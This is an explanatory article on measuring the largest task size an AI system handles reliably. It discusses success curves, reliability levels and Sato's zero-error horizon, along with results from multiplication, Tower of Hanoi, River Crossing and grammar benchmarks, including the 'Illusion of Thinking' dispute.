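# Measuring the Largest Task an AI System Can Reliably Handle, and Its Use in Safety Evaluation

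## What it means to measure the largest reliable task

One way to describe an AI system's competence is by the size of the largest task of some kind that it handles reliably. Multiplication is a simple example. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on products of whole numbers, without a calculator and with the instruction to answer with only the integer. The model got every product right when both factors were at most 126, but it gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. A user who knows this limit knows where errors begin, which they couldn't learn from an average score. Researchers apply the same idea to much larger tasks, including software jobs that take a skilled person many hours, and people concerned with AI safety follow the results closely.

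GPT-5.2 is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces its output one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time. Many language models can write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which changes what they can do. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models that answered without this written reasoning did very poorly on multiplication. Models with a large allowance for reasoning did better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, such as running a program, and reading the result before choosing the next action. The software that connects the model to its tools and runs this loop is called the scaffold. Sato points out that an agent with a calculator may have no upper limit on multiplication,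 though it can still make mistakes by not calling the calculator or by mishandling the result. A measured limit therefore applies to the whole set-up, including the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed.

### From a success curve to a boundary

An instance is one concrete problem of a given kind, such as 127 × 82. Its size is a number that orders instances from small to large. Sato used the larger of the two factors, so 127 × 82 has size 127. For each size n, let p(n) be the probability that the system solves a randomly chosen instance of that size. The success curve is the graph of p(n) against n.

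Some success curves are very steep. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small open models bare multiplication problems to complete, with a limit of ten new tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the products right when both factors had two digits, 18% with two and three digits, 11.6% with two and four, 2.6% with three and three, and 0.8% with three and four.

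To reduce such a curve to a single number, the tester chooses a required success rate, the reliability level q. The capability boundary is the largest size n for which p(m) is at least q at every size m up to n. Requiring q at every size matters when the curve dips and then recovers. Suppose a system succeeds on 99% of instances at size 1, 95% at size 2, 70% at size 3 and 90% at size 4. At a reliability level of 80%, its boundary is 2. Its success rate is above 80% again at size 4, but a user who gives it every task up to size 4 can expect it to fail on about 30% of those at size 3.

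If the curve only falls, the boundary is the size at which it crosses q. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this assumption for software tasks and writes the boundary as p⁻¹(q), the inverse of the success curve. The assumption is convenient and often fair, but it does not always hold for individual models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem in a set. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the share of problems left unsolved both rose and fell as the shortest problems gained digits.

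Accuracy on a fixed test differs from the largest reliable task because it averages the success curve over whatever sizes the tester included, so it changes with the mix of sizes even when the system stays the same. Bolton and colleagues tested Gemma on 8,100 problems with two two-digit factors and a total of 8,000 problems of the four larger kinds. Its accuracy over all five kinds works out to about 25%. With equal numbers of each kind, the same success rates would average about 15%.

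The range tested can also hide differences between systems. Sato ran the Qwen2.5 family of open models on every product up to 99 × 99. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) both scored 98.6%, but the smaller one made its first error at size 34 and the larger one at size 43. Testing only up to 50 × 50 would show little difference even between the 72-billion and 7-billion versions. Over the full range, the 7-billion version made almost five times as many errors as the 72-billion one.

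The boundary, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the range the tester picks, but it still depends on how the tester defines size. For example, the products 126 × 2 and 126 × 126 have the same size only because Sato ordered them by the larger factor. Sato's conclusion that the boundary is free of the tester's arbitrary choices therefore goes a little too far.

### Three readings of "reliably"

The definition does not specify q, and "reliably" can mean quite different things. The strictest meaning is no errors at all. Sato's 126 is a limit of this kind, called the zero-error horizon. The model got all 15,876 products up to that size right and at least one wrong at the next size.

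Other testers require a high success rate, such as 80% or 99%, and accept occasional errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how many tasks must all succeed. If tasks are independent, a system with a 99% success rate completes a hundred in a row only 37% of the time, and one with an 80% success rate completes ten in a row about 11% of the time.

A third convention requires success half the time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses it to define the time horizon, which is the length of software task (in skilled human working time) that an AI system completes with 50% probability. A 50% success rate is not reliable in the everyday sense, but it gives a fixed level for comparing systems. It is also more than enough when a single success is sufficient and failed attempts have few consequences, so an intruder probing a computer network needs a much lower q than a pharmacist checking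 doses.

### Random failure and consistent failure

Language models usually choose each token by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same instance can end differently. A success rate of 50% at some size is therefore ambiguous. The system might have a 50% chance of solving each instance of that size, or it might solve half of the instances on every run and miss the other half on every run. The success curve is the same in either case because p(n) averages over both instances and runs.

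Trying again or taking a vote among several runs helps when a system fails at random. More runs don't help when it fails consistently, and if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, a vote will make that answer look trustworthy.

Liu and colleagues recorded repeated attempts at 50 problems for each operation and number of digits, and the results show both kinds of failure. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 (a number system with only the digits 0 to 6) on the first attempt, and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 93%, so these failures look almost entirely random. On multiplications of seven or more digits in base 7, the same model never produced a correct answer.

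DeepSeek-R1-14B, a larger relative, is a mixed case. It solved 14% of six-digit multiplication problems in base 7 on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, the second figure would be about 99%. Some problems were probably much harder for the model than others of the same length, although a first-attempt rate from 50 problems is rather uncertain. The model may also be able to solve a problem it failed 32 times, since a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after 32 attempts about 72% of the time.

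AI systems also often fail consistently on METR's software tasks. METR runs each system repeatedly on the same tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian compared the results across 228 tasks and 26 systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on task length and the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of pairs. So a system with a 50% success rate at some task length often succeeds consistently on some tasks of that length and fails consistently on others, and length alone does not show which.

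Multiplication instances of the same size differ in difficulty partly because some need more carries. The product 40 × 22 needs none, while 99 × 55 needs a carry in three columns. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as carries increased at every digit size where they had enough examples to compare. However, the number of carries does not predict every answer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which small changes to the factors turned a right answer into a wrong one, even under deterministic decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token. Sato's definition of the zero-error horizon assumes this kind of decoding. A model that fails an instance then fails it every time, so p(n) is the share of instances of size n that the model solves.

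### Precedents in the study of people

Psychologists have measured people in much the same way. In the digit span test, a person repeats increasingly long lists of digits in order. The version in *Cognitive Load and Working Memory in Multimedia Video Podcasts* started with two digits and added one only after a participant had repeated at least two lists correctly. It ended when the participant failed twice at the same length, and the score was the longest list recalled. Participants in *Towards a reliable measure of motor working memory* instead attempted every length from two digits to nine, and the score was the greatest length they repeated without error. As worded, that rule gives a 6 to someone who makes a mistake at five digits and then gets six right. That person's capability boundary would be below 6, because it requires success at every smaller size as well.

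The test can also be scored at more than one reliability level. *Auditory Digit Span Test*, Borchert's manual for testing software, describes two measures. The traditional one is a maximum length that allows two errors. The newer one, the mean span, is the length a participant should get right 50% of the time.

Research on the senses went through a similar change. A threshold was originally the faintest light or sound that a person could detect. But people notice the same faint light on some trials and miss it on others, so there is no single faintest light that a person can detect. Psychologists came to define the threshold as the intensity that a person detects a stated share of the time, usually half.

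Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing, puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Its simplest form bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and it uses log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 80% the log-odds are about 1.4, at 99% about 4.6, and at 20% about −1.4. The Rasch formula is

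log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Solving for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). For a test taker of fixed ability, p falls along an S-shaped curve as questions get harder. It starts near 1 for very easy questions, drops fastest in the middle and flattens out near 0. When difficulty equals ability, the log-odds are 0 and p is 0.5. Ability in this theory is therefore a capability boundary at 50% reliability, with task size measured by difficulty.

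The same formula puts the 80% boundary 1.4 units of difficulty below the ability and the 99% boundary 4.6 units below it. There is no 100% boundary, because the logistic curve approaches 1 without reaching it. A zero-error result can come only from checking instances one by one.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied these methods to AI and used the name "agent characteristic curve" for the curve showing how a system's success rate falls as difficulty rises. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also defines ability as the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time, but lets the steepness of the curve vary instead of fixing it as Rasch did. It then defines ability more generally as the area under the curve. For a logistic curve that starts close to 100% at zero difficulty, the two measures are nearly equal, but the area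 doesn't require any assumption about the curve's shape.

A recent example shows how much the measured task size depends on the success rate a tester requires. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gave twelve language models sequences to continue. The difficulty of a sequence, in bits, was roughly the information in the smallest hint that let a small reference model continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model used. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, the fitted logistic curve falls to a two-thirds success rate at 129 bits and one third at 190 bits. Its ability, defined as the 50% boundary, is therefore near 160 bits, and its 80% boundary is near 98 bits. It has no 99% boundary, because the curve reaches only about 97% even at zero difficulty. The fit rests on 51 puzzles and pins down the middle of the curve far better than the top, so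 it doesn't prove that the model fails one trivial puzzle in forty. Any claim of near-perfect reliability depends on the top of the curve.

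## Choosing a scale of size and generating the instances

Hernández-Orallo needed a reference model to work out how difficult each sequence was. Most testers prefer a simpler measure of size that they can set before any model attempts the task, such as the number of digits in a factor or pieces in a puzzle.

To locate a capability boundary, the tester has to be able to choose any task size, because untested sizes leave gaps in the success curve. Difficulty should rise with size, at least on average. A program should be able to check the answers, since there may be thousands of them. The instances should be new, because a model may have memorised any puzzle that was on the internet when its developers collected the training data. The scale should have no upper limit. Otherwise, better models will eventually solve nearly everything on it, and their boundary will lie beyond its largest tasks.

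That last condition is stricter than ranking models requires. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish ceiling saturation, where the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. They consider a benchmark obsolete only in the second case, since a test that is too easy for the best models can still separate the others. But ceiling saturation already hides the best models' boundaries, which are usually the ones safety evaluators most want to know.

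### Digits, pieces, moves and grammars

Multiplication meets these conditions fairly well. Anyone can generate longer factors, and a calculator can check the answer. Small products are common in training text, but there are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit factors, and most have probably never appeared there.

Puzzles require longer answers. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move the other n − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 7 for 3 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575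 for 20. A short program can replay an answer and find the first illegal move.

The size of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be measured in disks or in moves, and the choice changes the shape of the success curve. Suppose a system gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against disks, but a steady decline when plotted against moves, because each extra move multiplies the success rate by 0.999.

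Grammar tasks also have two sizes, because the tester can add rules to the grammar or lengthen the string of symbols being checked against it. *RELIC*, a benchmark published by Petty, Hu and colleagues in July 2026, gave models a grammar and a string and asked whether the grammar generates the string. The grammar is a list of replacement rules, such as "S becomes A followed by B" or "A becomes the symbol t43". It generates a string if replacements starting from S can produce exactly that string. Standard methods take time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the number of rules doubles the time, while doubling the string's length multiplies it by eight.

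| Size | Example | How the work grows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | Multiplying two numbers | With the square of the digits, by the school method | Factors of equal length need different numbers of carries |
| Puzzle pieces | Disks in the Tower of Hanoi | Doubles with each disk | Answers soon become very long |
| Required moves | The same puzzle | In proportion to the moves | Leaves out how hard each move is to find |
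| String length | Checking a string against a grammar | With the cube of the length | A guess is right half the time |
| Grammar size | The same task | In proportion to the rules | Grammars of equal size differ in difficulty |

### When larger is not harder

Problems of the same size can vary enormously in difficulty. In a 3-SAT problem, the solver has to choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "x1 is true" or "x5 is false", and at least one of them must hold. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, note that random 3-SAT problems are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable. For 100 variables, that means about 426 clauses. With the same 100 variables and only 200 clauses, there are usually so many solutions that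 a search program soon finds one. With 1,000 clauses, the clauses conflict so much that the program can rule out a solution sooner than it could with 426.

If the tester measured size in clauses, difficulty would rise and then fall. A better scale keeps the ratio of clauses to variables near 4.26 and increases the number of variables. Search programs find formulas near this ratio hardest, but a language model's worst ratio could be different. Well above 4.26, most random formulas have no solution, so a tester who asks for a solution has to make sure one exists.

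The grammar task has a milder version of the same problem. Petty and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between grammars of similar size, and the same grammars were hard for most models, so the differences were not just noise. A tester who tries only one or two grammars at each size could easily put the boundary in the wrong place.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzle size became the subject of a public argument in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The study tested how large puzzles can get before reasoning models (language models that write out long chains of steps before answering) stop solving them. It used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks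 World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, along with counterparts of the last two that lacked the long reasoning. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers analysed 25 answers at each puzzle size and accepted an answer only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the goal state.

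On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. R1 still succeeded on 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks, but its accuracy collapsed at 9. On River Crossing, most models' accuracy collapsed at 3 pairs, a size that can be solved in 11 moves. Near the collapse, the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability for planning tasks.

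*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus model, replied the same month. Its most damaging criticism was that the Apple study had included River Crossing puzzles with no solution and marked every attempt at them as a failure. The puzzle can't be solved with 6 or more pairs and a boat for three people, so any system would have appeared to "collapse" at those sizes.

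Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. This limit explains failure at 13 disks or more, but Lawsen acknowledges that the models were already failing at 8 or 9. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which they don't do.

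Lawsen's fallback explanation was that models choose to stop early, and in one replication, a model's output did state that it would cut the answer short. This explanation doesn't fit the Apple data very well, because a model that stopped early would write legal moves and then leave the list unfinished. Instead, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with 10 disks.

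Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In the shortest solutions, the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk puzzle are exactly the whole 10-disk solution. The model therefore failed on moves that it could carry out in the smaller puzzle, so their difficulty can't be the reason. The cause might be random variation between answers, or the model may have approached the puzzle differently once it looked big.

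Lawsen then tried another format and asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. The result is good evidence that the models knew the method. It says little about whether they can carry it out for 32,767 moves, and it also removes the scale, because the program for 15 disks is the same as the program for 3. (Whether a test should allow tools is a separate question about what the boundary is supposed to describe.)

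In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with 6 or more pairs. They attributed the River Crossing change to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics", without saying plainly that the dropped instances had no solution. They kept their conclusion because the collapses at 8 disks and 3 pairs were unaffected. To test whether random token sampling caused the collapses, they ran R1 with the randomness turned off. It collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9, so randomness had been helping slightly.

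*The Illusion of Thinking* reports that giving models the solution algorithm didn't help on either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and concludes that models struggle even to execute prescribed steps. The Tower of Hanoi prompt did give the steps for solving the puzzle, but the Checker Jumping prompt gave a search procedure that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model following that procedure would still have to search for the solution, so its failure is weak evidence that models struggle to execute known steps.

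Both sides agreed that the number of moves isn't a valid way to rank different puzzles by difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, 5-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Lawsen's explanation is that a simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training data. These explanations could both be true, and nothing in the study favors one over the other.

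### What later reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each configuration ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position that the last one had reached. The model still struggled from about 8 disks even though no single answer was long, so output limits were not the whole explanation for the original collapse. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from 4 disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal.

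For River Crossing, they tested only solvable puzzles. A boat for two can take at most 3 pairs across and a boat for three at most 5, while a boat for four can handle any number. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, including the 3-pair puzzle that most of the Apple study's models had failed. It also reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst on 4 and 5 pairs with a boat for three.

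The 100-pair puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rule. The solution takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. With 5 pairs and three seats, very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is therefore a usable scale only if the tester keeps the boat the same, and with a boat for three that scale ends at 5 pairs.

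The collapse near 8 disks was a real result for particular 2025 models writing out their own solutions, but at least one system built from language models has gone well past it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a task of more than a million moves, without a mistake.

### Avoiding false boundaries

An unsolvable instance or an output limit creates a false boundary, a size at which success drops for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Some later generators guard against both problems. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates instances for 44 tasks in 117 variations. Solver programs check that each instance has a solution, and if there are several, the scoring accepts any of them. Otherwise, in puzzles such as N-Queens, a model could lose credit for a correct answer that differs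 from the tester's.

BeyondBench also estimates how long the answer will be. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's output limit, the program cuts the problem's size by 20% and tries again. For a limit of 32,000 tokens, the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzle has 8 disks. Its solution needs about 3,060 tokens, which leaves the rest for reasoning. Reducing the size avoids problems whose answers wouldn't fit within the limit, but a model with a larger limit may get larger problems. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if the tester also reports the sizes each one received.

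Claims about fresh instances also need care. Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10^30 possible problems for each of their hardest tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. But ten disks on three pegs have only 59,049 legal arrangements. Allowing any start and any goal gives about 3.5 billion puzzles, so most of the variety would have to come from labels or wording. A model can also solve a new instance with a known method. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can apply it to a starting position that nobody has written down.

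Testers can also separate the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi prompt that explains how to find each move but requires only the first 30. The disks have shuffled labels, so a model can't just copy a familiar solution. Those 30 moves involve only the five smallest disks. Adding more disks would enlarge the puzzle without lengthening the answer, so a drop in success would have to come from something other than length.

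Recording more than the final result can help explain a failure. In *LEAD* (2026), models receive the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and have to write each move and the resulting position. The tester can then tell whether a model picked the wrong move or picked the right one and lost track of the pieces.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid long answers because, they argue, when an answer grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, it's hard to tell a reasoning failure from a shortage of tokens. In their benchmark, ProofGrid, models write, check and repair short logical proofs. A program checks every step, and the problems and answers take up only a few pages. But a proof has no single obvious size, so it's harder to say where on a scale a model's limit lies.

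### What the newer generators measured

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, including the GPT-5 family. On the ten hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.38%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.60% and Llama-3.3-70B 26.91%. These averages combine results across tasks and sizes, so they don't show the largest size any model can reliably handle.

The RELIC results come closer to showing a size limit. Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested eight models on them. The five OpenAI models date from April 2025, and the paper has no scores for newer ones. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, while the three small open models were at chance. Accuracy dropped sharply at a string length between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was at or below chance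 on the largest grammars.

Strings that the grammar does not generate were random sequences of symbols, which are easier to reject than a valid string with one small change, so the scores may overstate the models' ability. As strings got longer, the models' written reasoning grew, then began to shrink after reaching only about a tenth of the length allowed. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from applying the rules to guessing as this happened. The decline resembles the drop in effort reported in the Apple study, but it occurred in a task where every question has a correct one-word answer.

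Petty and colleagues also computed the longest string on which each model was still reliably better than chance, and found that this length broadly tracked scores on other reasoning benchmarks. The length is a capability boundary with a very low reliability level. METR's 50% level would be useless for yes-or-no questions, because a model that always answers "yes" meets it on a balanced test.

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested newer models on nine puzzles, including three from the Apple study. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen Plus, along with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all instances and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Overall, performance dropped most between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. The ranking of the models depended on the puzzle. Only Gemini and DeepSeek got through level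 4 on the Tower of Hanoi, while GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on 3-SAT and solved problems up to level 6. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

Utsho and colleagues call these drops "reasoning collapse" and take their suddenness as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics instead of algorithms. But their formula multiplies together the chances of success on each move, so a system that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would also fail suddenly as disks are added. Their "collapse" category also includes answers that don't finish within the token budget, which they did not raise for larger puzzles. They don't describe checking that the River Crossing instances had a solution.

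The study also doesn't give the number of disks, pairs or clauses at each level, so its boundaries can't be compared with the 8 disks reported in 2025. A step from level 3 to level 4 could add one disk or several, and each added disk doubles the work.

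## Testing every instance until the first error

Most puzzle benchmarks test only a sample of instances at each size, so they can miss a rare failure on an easy problem. In January 2026, Sato proposed the zero-error horizon for settings where a single mistake could do serious harm. To measure it, the tester tries every instance, starting with the smallest, until the system gets one wrong.

Sato fixes a model, a kind of problem and a prompt. B_n is the set of all instances of size n, and T_n is the set of all instances of size n or smaller. For multiplication, B_3 contains the five products whose larger factor is 3 (1 × 3, 2 × 3, 3 × 3, 3 × 2 and 3 × 1), and T_3 contains all nine products up to 3 × 3. C is the set of instances that the model answers correctly with that prompt. The zero-error horizon is

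max{n : T_n ⊆ C}

which is the largest n for which every instance in T_n is also in C. It is the capability boundary at a reliability level of 100%. The definition assumes deterministic decoding, also known as greedy decoding, because C would otherwise change from run to run.

A program generates every instance of size 1 and checks the model's answers, then does the same for size 2, and so on. At the first wrong answer, it stops and reports the previous size as the horizon. Sato calls the failing instance a limiter. Anyone with access to the model can use the limiter to confirm with a single request that the horizon is no higher, but confirming that it is no lower takes a request for every smaller instance. A limiter also exposes scoring mistakes. If the program misreads a correct answer, an accuracy figure changes only slightly and the mistake is easy to miss, but the search for a horizon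 stops at that instance, and the tester can read what the model wrote.

### The results for GPT-5.2

Sato tested GPT-5.2 on four tasks. In three of them, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s (parity), check whether every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, or find the smallest number of colours needed to give linked nodes different colours (graph colouring).

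| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Instances up to the horizon | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82, answered as 10314 |
| Parity | Length of the string | 4 | 30 | 11000, answered as odd |
| Balanced parentheses | Length of the string | 10 | 2,046 | An unbalanced string of 11, answered as balanced |
| Graph colouring | Number of nodes | 4 | 75 | A graph that needs 2 colours, answered as 3 |

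(The count for graphs treats the same shape with different node labels as different instances.)

The four horizons can't be compared, because a horizon of 4 is based on 30 instances in one task and 75 in another. Even the shortest record is too good to be explained by guessing, which would get all 30 parity questions right about once in a billion tries. The failures are still surprising. The model got a string of 11 parentheses wrong, even though an odd number of parentheses can't be balanced and it could have answered correctly just by counting them.

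The parentheses task also shows that a program can have high accuracy but a short horizon. Only 64 of the 2,046 strings of up to 10 parentheses are balanced, so a program that always answered "no" would score 97%. Its horizon would be 1, because it would get the two-character string "()" wrong.

The horizon doesn't measure how accurate a model is beyond that size. There are 253 products of size 127, and one wrong answer ends the search, so GPT-5.2 might get the other 252 right or miss dozens of them.

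These results almost certainly describe the model without written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, reasoning is off by default. Users can set the temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) only when reasoning is off, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. With reasoning on, an outside tester therefore can't measure GPT-5.2's horizon exactly as Sato defines it.

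Sato also tried the reasoning version, GPT-5.2-Thinking, through the web interface in January 2026, and it often called unbalanced strings balanced. Reasoning therefore didn't remove the weakness. But we can't tell how much it helped, because answers in the web interface vary from run to run and Sato tried many strings without giving a success rate.

Later models have improved at multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal check in which each model computes seven fixed products, five times each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. However, seven products can't establish a zero-error horizon, and some models in the check wrote out their working, which Sato's prompt did not allow.

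No model had solved the nine-digit product in May 2025, but the size of the improvement since then is uncertain because the earlier program compared answers with a rounded product and may have counted a correct answer as wrong. Inspecting a limiter would reveal this kind of scoring error.

### Random errors and the Qwen2.5 models

Each extra instance makes a perfect record less likely. Suppose a model fails on 1% of products, scattered at random. Its chance of correctly answering all 100 products up to 10 × 10 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the 400 products up to 20 × 20, the chance is about 2%. More than half of such models would have a horizon of 8 or less. Because the number of products grows with the square of the size, doubling the typical horizon would require cutting the error rate to a quarter of its original value.

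Sato compared horizons with accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family, and also repeated the search with four other prompts.

| Qwen2.5 version | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Horizon, main prompt | Range over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
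| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

Between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points while the horizon barely moved.

The 32-billion version's 140 errors must have been concentrated among the larger products. If they had been scattered at random, the chance of finding none among the 1,089 products up to 33 × 33 would be well under one in a million.

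Sato explains this as a shift from memorised answers to a procedure. A model that relies on memory has gaps wherever its training data lacked a product, so it can easily get a small product wrong. After it learns something like long multiplication, it mostly makes errors on products with many carries, which tend to be large.

The limiters are consistent with this explanation. The smallest version answered 1 × 1 with 2. The 1.5-billion version answered 1 × 21 with 42, perhaps confusing it with 2 × 21. The 32-billion version answered 34 × 29 with 1006 instead of 986, an error a person might make by mishandling a carry.

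A rising horizon is by itself weak evidence that a model is using a procedure, because a model that had memorised every product up to 40 × 40 would also have a horizon of at least 40. Sato therefore looked for other signs, including whether models did better on products that appear often in C4, a large collection of web text. The rank correlation between frequency and correctness fell from 0.27 for the smallest version to 0.04 for the largest.

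Part of that fall, though, occurs because the correlation can't be very high when a model makes few errors. Even if every error fell on the rarest products, the correlation could reach only about 0.21 for the 72-billion version, compared with 0.86 for the smallest. As a share of this maximum, it still fell, but much less sharply, from roughly 31% to 18%.

Sato also counted errors that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. Such an answer is close to correct and has the right last digit, as it would after a slip in long multiplication. These made up 58% of errors in the smallest version and 90% in the largest, and GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was off by exactly 100. But 58% is already high for a model that supposedly relies on memory, so this pattern can't be unique to models that follow a procedure.

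In a statistical model fitted to all the answers, carries reduced the chance of success more in larger versions, as one would expect if larger versions rely more on calculation. This is probably the most direct of the three pieces of evidence.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study of addition, gives stronger evidence for newer models. It asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. It counted a mistake as a "close carry" error if the first wrong digit was one too high where the next column summed to 9, or one too low where it summed to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one number sideways before adding. A model could not memorise a useful share of such long sums, and a column-by-column method would produce both kinds of mistake.

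### Are sizes inside the horizon safe?

Sato argues that a tester can treat sizes inside the horizon as safe and those outside it as dangerous. On that basis, users could trust GPT-5.2 with mental arithmetic on two-digit numbers, though Sato adds that this is not certain. The measurement proves only that the model answered every instance up to that size correctly with one exact prompt and greedy decoding.

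Changing the prompt can change the horizon a lot. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made no errors up to size 15 with the main prompt, but it made an error at size 13 with a prompt that opened with "You are a calculator". The 14-billion-parameter version's horizon rose from 26 with the main prompt to 43 with another.

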